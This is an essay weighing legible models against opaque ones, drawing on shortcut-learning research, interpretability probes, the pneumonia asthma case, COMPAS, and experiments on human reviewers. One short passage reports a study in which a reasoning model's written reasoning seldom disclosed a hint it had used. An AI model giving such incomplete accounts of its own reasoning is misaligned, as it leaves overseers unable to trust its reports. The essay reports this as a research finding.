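*Epistemic Compression* (2026) tabulates how simple and complex models scored in several fields on data that differed from their training data. The simple model scored higher at predicting hospital readmission (0.68 against 0.65), sepsis (0.74 against 0.63) and cancer outcomes from gene expression (0.69 against 0.62). Two models of reoffending both scored 0.65, although one used only two variables. A neural network scored higher than the simple model at predicting income (0.88 against 0.80).

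The paper counts more wins for simplicity than these scores justify. For predicting deaths in intensive care, it names logistic regression the winner for its stability, although the neural network scored higher on the new data, 0.740 against 0.716. Stability helps an agency somewhat, because it can plan better if it knows roughly how accurate its model will be next year. But an agency that wants fewer errors should normally choose the model that scores higher in the new setting. Each row also compares only one or two models of each kind, so a weak complex model can make simplicity look better than it is, just as comparison with the old stress criterion for aftershocks made deep learning look better than it was.

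### When the simplest cue stops working

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how neural networks' preference for simple functions can ruin their predictions when conditions change. They made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Every image in one class had a zero and a car, and every image in the other had a one and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class.

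The trained networks used only the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits so that they no longer matched the classes, the networks did no better than chance, although the vehicles still matched the classes. Shuffling only the vehicles made essentially no difference.

Shah and colleagues also used artificial data and measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes. In one dataset, the simplest cue needed one piece but allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the others needed four and allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simplest cue, and this reliance reduced accuracy even without a shift. Averaging several networks didn't solve the problem. The researchers designed these datasets to separate the cues cleanly and only conjecture that the results apply more widely.

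*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a less artificial example, a well-known demonstration in which networks recognized cows in photographs by the grass behind them. Its author knows of no generic solution to this problem.

*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes experiments in which deeper networks leaned more heavily on easy shortcuts, along with a theoretical analysis in which linear models had no such bias. That might seem to favour the agency's scorecard, but linear models can also prefer a shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with a core cue that is always right and a spurious cue that is right with probability α. If the cues have strengths β_c and β_s, the model favours the spurious one when

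β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

The first step of gradient descent from zero gives each cue a weight proportional to its strength times its correlation with the answer. That correlation is 1 for the core cue and 2α − 1 for a spurious cue that is right a fraction α of the time. If grass, the spurious cue, is twice as strong as the cow's shape, the core cue, and is right 95% of the time, the product is 1.8 for grass and 1 for shape, so grass gets more weight. If grass is right only 70% of the time, its product falls to 0.8 and shape gets more weight. Strength is the size of the numbers that record a cue, so changing the units can change which cue gets more weight.

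The problem is worse when the right rule is complicated. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) considers a network that must learn to flag a case when exactly one of two inputs is yes. If the data also contain a simple shortcut that is usually right, the network provably learns the shortcut first. It then needs more cases to learn the rule than it would without the shortcut.

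More training data can favor a better rule over a simple shortcut, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026). The paper treats learning as a search for the shortest total description, counting both the rule and the corrections needed to recover the data from it. For example, suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and is wrong 10% of the time, while a better rule takes 500 bits and is wrong 2% of the time. Corrections take about 0.47 bits per case for the shortcut and 0.14 for the better rule, so the better rule gives the shorter total once there are more than about 1,470 cases. If the shortcut is never wrong in the training data, adding more similar data won't cause the switch.

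The complicated cue may also be the unreliable one. For example, a combination of hospital codes may predict illness only at the hospital that uses them. Kasetty and colleagues find that limiting the training data can help in such cases, because it keeps a network from learning the cue.

### Readable probes on a language model

Researchers can test how well legible classifiers hold up when conditions change by building probes on a large language model. The model represents a text as thousands of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that uses them to answer a question about the text, such as whether it is grammatical. A dense linear probe gives a weight to every activation, so its weights are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the activations using a large dictionary of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many seem to have a readable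 meaning. A sparse probe uses a small selection of these features.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared sparse probes, which use readable features, with dense probes on 113 datasets. They hoped the readable features would help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no consistent advantage. Under ordinary conditions, sparse probes beat the best alternative on only 2.2% of the datasets. For eight tasks, the researchers also changed the test texts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and the sparse probes often lost more accuracy than the dense ones.

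A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Someone who read the description would have expected it to work in both languages. Reading the description did help the researchers diagnose the failure, because they could translate the phrase into 15 languages and see where the feature responded. When they removed features whose descriptions looked irrelevant, the AUC on the changed texts rose by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, far less than it had fallen because of the shift.

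Other tests are more mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested probes that classify questions as answerable or unanswerable. On familiar data, the best sparse features were right about 80% of the time and dense probes about 90%, but a few sparse features matched the dense probe on one of the new datasets. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that both sparse and dense probes fail on combinations of concepts that were absent from their training data. A dense probe therefore doesn't guarantee reliability on new data either, but being readable didn't make the sparse ones more robust.

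### Simplified stand-ins for a network

An agency that has bought an opaque network might ask for a simpler version that people can study in its place. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions behave like the originals. They trained small language models on strings of nested brackets of 20 types, such as ([]){}. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to identify which opening bracket is still unmatched.

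Part of each model compares vectors of 32 numbers to select which earlier bracket to use. The researchers simplified this part by keeping only the four directions in which the vectors varied most. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it. Another simplification, which made the model select exactly one earlier bracket, did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. Judging a network by a simplified version can therefore make it seem less or more reliable than it is.

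Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code and then tested on other programming languages. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests an explanation. In one network, keeping two directions preserved an easy feature perfectly, but a harder feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. A simplification that keeps the largest variation in familiar data can discard smaller variation that the network needs for unfamiliar cases.

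Studying the original network can be more informative. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 models trained to recognize properly nested strings of a single kind of bracket. They could succeed on the training data either by checking the nesting or by checking only that there were as many opening brackets as closing ones. The two rules give different answers for `)(`, which has one of each but isn't properly nested. Models with components that tracked nesting depth usually applied the nesting rule to new strings, so their internal structure helped predict what they would do. But some of these components suppressed the rule, and bracket strings are far simpler than court records.

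### Stable causes and convenient correlates

A simple rule keeps working when conditions change if its input keeps the same relation to the outcome, and fails if the input merely happened to correlate with it. The safest input is usually a cause that the change doesn't affect, or a direct measurement of that cause's effects. Last week's flu figure is useful because it rises with anything that makes more people ill, including a new virus. Flu searches also rise with illness, but they rise with news coverage too. A rule that identifies cows by the grass around them fails on a photo of a cow on a beach, because grass has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow.

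A very simple rule also has no other inputs to use if the ones it depends on stop being predictive. A model with several hundred inputs could in principle rely on those that remain predictive, but it also depends on more relations that can stop holding. The digit experiment shows that a second reliable cue does not help if training leads the network to ignore it.

A model that people can read can help the agency when conditions change, if someone knows the subject well enough to use it. A caseworker can see that the scorecard counts past missed court dates and ask why people missed them. If many had no way to reach the courthouse and the county has just opened a bus route, she has reason to distrust the points for missed dates. She can't easily raise the same question about a network with several hundred inputs.

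The agency can also test directly how both models handle some changes. It can fit them on every courthouse but one, test them on the one left out, and repeat this for each courthouse. To test for changes over time, it can fit them on earlier years and test them on the latest year. The network might keep its lead of two percentage points, or lose it wherever local habits differ. If no courthouse in the files has texted reminders, neither test can show how the models will perform when courts start doing so.

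## Case reports: what reading a model has revealed, and what it has missed

A held-out test compares a model's predictions with outcomes in the files, so it can't reveal a mistake that comes from the files. Someone who reads the model may notice the mistake if they know something the files leave out, as with the caseworker who knew about the new bus route.

The main argument for legibility is that reading a model gives a second kind of evidence about it, drawn from knowledge that is not in the data. This works only if the reader knows the relevant fact and looks at the right part of the model.

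### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project on the cost of health care compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but on a second dataset their lead was only about 0.02.

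Another method produced if-then rules, which were less accurate but readable. One rule assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But the predictions were meant to help decide who could safely go home, and an asthma patient at home would not get intensive care.

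Suppose 5% of asthma patients died after intensive care and 20% would have died at home. A model that predicts 5% will do better on held-out records from the same hospitals than one that predicts 20%, even though a doctor needs the 20% figure before sending someone home. A larger test on such records would only have increased confidence in the dangerous model.

The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They could have corrected this, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. The project therefore chose logistic regression. The regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could change its asthma weight by hand.

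Choosing the regression over the network may have made predictions less accurate. In the first dataset, among pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the regression gave the survivor the higher risk in 23% of pairs, compared with 14% for the network. Caruana and colleagues don't report how patients fared under either model, so the case doesn't show that choosing the readable one saved lives.

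### A second reading, twenty years later

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the second dataset, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They fitted an additive model, then a version with ten more terms for pairs of inputs. A doctor can view every term as a chart.

| Model | AUC on 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
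| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |

The old network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the best additive model was roughly as accurate as the network. Caruana and colleagues don't report such a result for the dataset where the network's lead was much larger.

The charts showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project had missed the lung disease and chest pain patterns. According to a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody noticed because the old method had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

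That explanation seems incomplete, because a logistic regression normally has a weight for every input. If this one did, the chest-pain and lung-disease patterns were visible in the model that the project chose for its readability, and its readers still overlooked them.

Reading the charts also revealed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had entered zero for anything they considered normal. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a similar benefit from her work on New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped her team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which she says improved the predictions significantly.

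Other features of the pneumonia charts are harder to judge. Predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, and that the second may reflect how doctors treat very old patients or be an accident of fitting. A reader can easily think of an explanation for a jump that has no real cause. Caruana and colleagues also warn against treating the curves as causal, because adding or removing an input would change some of the other curves.

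Even a readable kind of model can become too large to read. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using an additive model with more than 4,000 terms. It was about as accurate as boosted trees. They showed only the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. That can help a doctor understand one prediction, but a dangerous term could easily go unread among thousands of others.

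### COMPAS and the two-input formula

COMPAS, a risk score used by US courts, is opaque because its formula is a trade secret. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains that the company Equivant owns COMPAS and bases the score on 137 questions defendants are asked after arrest, such as whether their parents ever went to prison. Scores range from 1 to 10, and 8 or more counts as high risk. COMPAS can predict reoffending and also failure to appear in court, which is the problem the agency faces.

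In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS on defendants from Broward County, Florida. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that COMPAS was correct 65% of the time about who would reoffend within two years. Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression to two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, which was correct about 67% of the time.

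Rudin promotes an even simpler alternative, a list of three rules that she says is as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin describes it as using only age and past crimes, but a reader can see at once that it also uses sex. A reader can also see that its prediction for a woman with three prior offences changes from no arrest to arrest when she turns 21. A judge who finds this arbitrary can give the prediction less weight. The Rashomon set can be large when outcomes are noisy, which makes the tie in accuracy less surprising.

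These comparisons used data from the news organization ProPublica. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had mistakenly applied its two-year cut-off only to people who didn't reoffend, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the error hardly changes COMPAS's accuracy, but it makes that accuracy less impressive, because predicting that nobody would reoffend would then be right 64% of the time. COMPAS may still be useful for ranking people by risk, but if two inputs do as well as its 137 questions, courts have little reason to accept its secrecy.

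ProPublica's own concern was fairness. *Algorithmic fairness* summarizes ProPublica's 2016 analysis of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County. Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been classed as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had classed white defendants as low risk almost twice as often as Black ones. COMPAS's developer replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

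Both claims can be true. Suppose that, in each of two groups, 60% of people labelled high risk reoffend and 30% of those labelled low risk do. If 60 of 100 people in one group get the high-risk label, 52 people don't reoffend, and 24 of those 52 (46%) had been labelled high risk. If only 30 of 100 in the other group get it, 61 don't reoffend, and 12 of those 61 (20%) had been labelled high risk. Publishing the formula wouldn't settle which kind of equality courts should want. A short rule list wouldn't avoid the problem either, because a rule based on past offences will flag more people in whichever group has more recorded offences.

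### Legible models and after-the-fact explanations

Publishing the COMPAS formula would settle whether it uses race directly. ProPublica tried to find out by fitting its own formula to the COMPAS scores. Race still had a weight in that formula after ProPublica accounted for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that the scores depended on race.

Rudin rejects this inference. ProPublica's formula was linear, while COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If predicted risk is much higher for the very young and one group is younger on average, a linear age term will miss part of the difference in predicted risk between the groups. The race term will then account for some of what remains, even if COMPAS never used race.

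More broadly, Rudin argues that people confuse legible models with after-the-fact explanations. With a legible model, we can follow the calculation that produced the output. An after-the-fact explanation is a second model that imitates an opaque one, and it may reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin would call it a summary of predictions. She makes a similar complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relied on. In her example, the map offered as evidence that a picture shows a husky looks essentially the same as the map for a flute.

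A language model's written reasoning is also an output, and it may omit what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. They found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced, used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

Rudin argues that if an explanation is wrong for a tenth of cases, we can't trust the explanation or the model it explains. This seems too strict for someone looking for major faults, who can treat the explanation as a lead and check it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that even approximations can improve people's working understanding of an opaque system. Rudin's objection is stronger for the agency's caseworker, who is looking at one person's file and can't tell whether the explanation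 is wrong for that person.

Researchers can also test an opaque model directly, without building an imitation. The pneumonia researchers could have changed asthma from "yes" to "no" in each asthmatic patient's record and checked whether the network's prediction rose. There were 46 inputs, so they could have tested them all. This would probably have exposed the asthma pattern, though it could miss a pattern that depends on several inputs at once. It also requires unrestricted use of the model, which a secretive vendor may refuse.

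### Trusting what has passed its tests

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* notes that some authors have called the preference for interpretable models a potential "lethal prejudice". Suppose 1,000 people in a screening programme have cancer, and an opaque model detects 920 of them while a readable one detects 900. Choosing the readable model means missing 20 more cancers, and it is hard to argue that its readability benefits those patients.

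Doctors have often used effective treatments before anyone could explain them. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and only clinical trials showed that the theory was false. A reader who judges a model by whether its rules sound right could make the same mistake.

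Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this into a general account of trust, called computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm usually produces trustworthy results, whether or not anyone can follow its steps. Four kinds of evidence can show that it does:

- checks against known solutions and experimental data
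- tests of whether a result survives changes in the model's assumptions
- the record of past successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

They don't think a trustworthy result settles what to do. If an algorithm reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. After reviewing the wider debate, Blackman finds the case against opaque systems compelling for those that act autonomously, but not for medical AI in general.

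Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency only moves the problem of trust from an opaque algorithm to the program that displays its workings. Rudin could agree, since she makes a similar complaint about explanations. The argument doesn't apply to a model that was readable from the start. Durán and Jongsma ask whether building such models would defeat the purpose of using AI, but on the second pneumonia dataset a readable model was about as accurate as the network.

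The pneumonia case is a problem for anyone who relies on tests alone, because the network had done well on held-out patients. A defender of testing can reply that the researchers tested it for the wrong job. The network predicted deaths under usual care accurately, so it might have helped find patients who needed more than usual care. With fuller records of treatment, even a simple model could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

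This seems right about the source of the error. But the project didn't have those records, and the researchers noticed the problem by reading a rule. A clinical trial might also have exposed it, but only after asthma patients had been sent home because of the network's predictions. Reading the rule took little effort and put no patients at risk.

COMPAS gives the reliabilists more support. ProPublica found the score's unequal error rates, and Dressel and Farid found that two inputs predicted just as well. Both did so by comparing scores with outcomes, without seeing the formula. Yet Durán and Jongsma call COMPAS "highly accurate" in a footnote, which overstates the accuracy of a score that is right 65% of the time. Their account justifies trust in a model only when someone has checked its record, and COMPAS's record was poor.

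Rudin also points out two ways a tested model can fail in use. First, typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS questionnaires. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of questionnaires contain at least one error, compared with 2% for a formula with two inputs, which a defendant can also check himself. Second, COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS leaves it out. A one-line notice would fix that without revealing the formula, so adequate documentation can provide part of what people want from legibility.

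*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* adds that if doctors prefer readable systems to more accurate opaque ones, designers have a reason to build readable ones, because an accurate model helps nobody if doctors won't use it. This is a good reason to consider readability, but it depends on doctors' preferences and doesn't show that reading a model improves their decisions.

### A theorem against simple scores

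In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that a simple score can reduce fairness as well as accuracy. The arguments so far assumed that it could reduce only accuracy. In their model, an institution ranks applicants and admits those at the top. Efficiency is the average quality of those admitted, and equity is the share of them from a disadvantaged group. Applicants whose other features are the same have the same average quality whichever group they belong to, but fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the features that go with high quality. A simple score puts applicants with different features into the same cell and gives them all the cell's average.

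Suppose 1,000 people apply to a college, and only those who are good at both math and essays will do well there. The numbers below follow the pattern of the paper's example.

| Good at | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 360 | 10 |
| Mathematics only | 90 | 40 |
| Essays only | 40 | 90 |
| Neither | 10 | 360 |

To keep things simple, the college looks only at mathematics. It has 500 applicants who are good at it, and if it picks 100 of them at random, about 74 will do well and 10 will come from the disadvantaged group. If it instead first admits the ten disadvantaged applicants who are good at both subjects, then fills the other 90 places at random from the remaining 490, about 76 will do well and 17 will be disadvantaged. The new rule is at least as good on both counts however many applicants the college admits.

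Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple score of this kind can be improved on both counts, and that using one gives people a reason to discriminate. Among applicants who are good at mathematics, 80% of the advantaged group are also good at essays, compared with 20% of the disadvantaged group. A college that wants only the best students and ignores essays will therefore do better by ranking advantaged applicants higher, which it would have no reason to do if it read the essays.

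The theorem shows only that a better rule exists, not that replacing a simple score with a complex one will make decisions fairer. The better rule in the example favours disadvantaged applicants over others with the same marks, which the law may forbid if the groups are racial. Full accuracy doesn't guarantee equity either. If the college fills its 370 places with exactly the people who are good at both subjects, only ten places go to the disadvantaged group, compared with about 37 under the mathematics-only rule.

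The proof does little to support COMPAS, which uses 137 questions but predicts no better than a model with two inputs. It also assumes that group membership has no effect once the other features are known. That assumption fails if people from different groups have the same features but different chances of a new arrest, as may happen when police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods.

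This result doesn't count against the additive pneumonia model either, because that model gives nearly every patient a separate score instead of grouping different patients together. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe simplification as only one way to make a model interpretable. The result matters more for the agency's five-input scorecard. A person with two missed dates may have kept every medical appointment since then, but the scorecard can't take this into account, however clearly it displays its points.

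### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret and use the output appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article requires a model whose calculation a person can follow.

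These duties don't apply yet. An amending law has postponed them, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### How often reading finds a fault

The pneumonia case shows that reading a model can expose a dangerous rule that a held-out test would miss, but not how often this happens. Researchers tell the asthma story because someone read the model and found a problem. People who read a model and correctly find nothing wrong rarely publish that, and people who overlook a fault usually don't know it. We know about the chest-pain and lung-disease patterns only because Caruana and colleagues fitted a new model to the same records twenty years later, and even then they only suspected that the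 cause was the same as for asthma.

The missing figure determines how reassuring a reading should be. Suppose the agency thinks a scorecard has a 30% chance of containing a serious fault, and a caseworker reads it and finds nothing. If she would notice such a fault 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 15%. If she would notice it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 28%.

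## Experiments with people who check a model's outputs

A reviewer's rate of noticing faults matters for single outputs too. Suppose a model that answers yes or no is right with probability a. Someone checks every output and reverses a share h of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. Reversing a wrong yes-or-no answer makes it right, so the share of correct final decisions is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

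Suppose a legible model is right 80% of the time (a = 0.80), and its reviewer corrects 40% of its errors (h = 0.40) but wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs (f = 0.05). The final accuracy is 0.84. An opaque model might be more accurate but harder to check, with a = 0.85, h = 0.10 and f = 0.05, which gives 0.8225. With the other values fixed, the legible model loses its lead once its h falls below about 0.31 or its f rises above about 0.07.

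In this example, the opaque model would be right 85% of the time without a reviewer, more often than either team. Its reviewer corrects 1.5 mistakes in every 100 outputs but introduces 4.25. Checking raises accuracy only when (1 − a)h is larger than af, so an agency that must have a reviewer has good reason to measure h and f.

### Felt trust and warranted trust

Many experiments measure how much people say they trust a model, or how often they accept its advice. The first is felt trust, which can be high even when the model is bad. People who trust a model only as far as is warranted will have a high h and a low f. *From Text to Trust* (2025), an experiment discussed below, defines overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people go along with, which is 1 − h. Its measure of underreliance corresponds to f.

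Acceptance rates can't show whether trust is warranted. In the example, the legible model's reviewer reverses 12% of all outputs, and final accuracy is 84%. Someone who reversed 12% at random would have the same acceptance rate, but final accuracy would be about 73%.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Online participants in the United States estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side using a linear regression. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The two-input formula was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000.

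Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception, so differences between the groups came from how the model was presented rather than its accuracy. Another group had no model.

In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and learned their real prices. For each of twelve more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. As the researchers expected, people who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately.

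This understanding did not make them use the model better. On ten ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with its formula hidden. Everyone with a model did better than people without one, but on average they would have done even better by accepting its predictions.

The last two apartments tested whether people would catch large mistakes. One was an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it at $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 was for bathrooms. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1,190,000. People with a model made worse estimates for that apartment than people without one.

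Three more experiments checked this result:

| Experiment | People | Main change | Effect of a visible formula on correcting the three-bathroom mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | People corrected less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | People corrected less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | People corrected less without the warning; no clear difference with it |

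Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. They also suggest that people who had just guessed the model's prediction correctly may have stuck near that figure. In the fourth experiment nobody had to guess the prediction, but the visible formula still made people worse at correcting mistakes, so sticking to a guess can't be the whole explanation. The success of the warning fits the distraction explanation. So does a later analysis of the first two experiments, which found that people who saw the eight-input formula did worst.

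People's stated confidence in a model was a poor guide to how closely they followed its advice. In the first experiment, people rated their confidence in the visible two-input model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than others rated theirs in the hidden eight-input model, but they followed its advice no more closely. The second experiment found no clear difference even in stated confidence.

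These results are evidence against the idea that showing a caseworker the formula will raise h. But the experiments tested a kind of mistake that people could notice without the formula, because everyone's screen showed the three bathrooms. In the pneumonia case, the fault was in the rule itself, and doctors who saw only predictions for individual patients might never have suspected it.

The readable formula also helped the researchers design the odd apartments. They noticed that it put a very high value on extra bathrooms, and they say that designing the apartments would have been harder with a black box. Studying the formula in advance therefore helped them find where it would fail, although seeing it while judging cases distracted people. The agency could ask someone to read the scorecard closely before approving it, then warn caseworkers on the kinds of case where it is likely to be wrong.

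### When a method looks too simple

Showing people a formula can also raise f, if they think less of a method once they see how simple it is. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, asked 509 online participants to forecast demand for ten products from charts of past demand. Participants then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own.

All the participants received the same forecasts. One group learned nothing about the algorithm, another learned that it averaged the last ten periods, and a third read an explanation of a neural network that produced the same numbers. The researchers measured the weight people put on the advice. If someone forecasts 900, sees advice of 1,000 and changes her forecast to 950, she has moved halfway to the advice, so the weight is 50%.

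| What people learned | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Weight on advice | Average error of final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 | 49% | 111 |
| A simple average | 6.36 | 36% | 135 |
| A neural network | 4.64 | 56% | 107 |

The people who understood the method best used it least and made the worst forecasts. They had no good reason to doubt it, because demand only varied around a steady level, and an average is the best forecast for such data. The method's error was 66, so every group should have relied on it more. People gave the method less weight if they thought it too simple for the task, but not if they thought it too complex.

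Haubitz and colleagues surveyed 450 students, and about 95% wanted to be told how an algorithm worked. But in an inventory exercise with the same class, students who got an explanation of a simple algorithm followed its advice less often than those who didn't, although its solutions were optimal.

We learn about f from this experiment but very little about h, because the advice was always the best available. If demand had been rising steadily, an average would have been too low every time, and people who knew the method could have corrected it. People who see that a method is simple may therefore be right to doubt it, but they need to know whether the task requires a more complicated one.

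Experienced employees made a similar mistake at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two algorithms that recommended how many products to send to each store. One was a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, and the other was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

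Employees overruled the readable average more often than the other algorithm. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that this led to more empty shelves, lower sales and lower revenue when the two algorithms performed about equally well. In interviews, employees described stories they had made up to explain the average's recommendations, and these stories gave them reasons to reject it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting.

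The Tapestry study is closer to the agency's situation than an online task is, but it doesn't isolate the effect of legibility, because employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. The researchers think that this knowledge reassured employees and, combined with the model's illegibility, led them to accept it more often. An agency might give its caseworkers the same reassurance about a readable model by involving them in building a scorecard.

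Openness can also create unwarranted trust. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better just because they believed they could get an explanation, even when they never read one. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. A vendor who publishes a formula that no caseworker reads might therefore lower h without improving anyone's understanding.

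### Why simple explanations seem probable

People who distrust simple algorithms may still prefer simple explanations. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one symptom each. When students were not told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

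That choice is reasonable if all three diseases are equally rare. So in a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases were independent, about 504 aliens would have both of the common ones, which made the two-disease explanation ten times as probable. More than a third of the students still found the single disease more satisfying.

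The students paid attention to the numbers, and fewer chose the single disease as it became less probable. But as a group they behaved as if they had considered it about four times as probable as the pair (95% interval 2.3 to 6) before taking the numbers into account.

Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have distorted people's memory. In a third experiment, 108 students saw 75 aliens tested for each disease and later estimated how common each disease was. When the two-disease explanation was twice as probable, students who chose the single disease put its frequency at 19% on average, while those who chose the pair put it at 8%. The true figure was just under 7%. The students made no such error about the other two diseases.

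Lombrozo weakened the preference for the single disease by telling participants how often the other two occurred together. When the pair was 1.5 times as probable as the single disease, 61% chose the single disease if they had to work out the pair's frequency themselves, but only 17% did if the questionnaire said that about 73 aliens had both. Asking for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one had a smaller effect, and 46% still chose the single disease.

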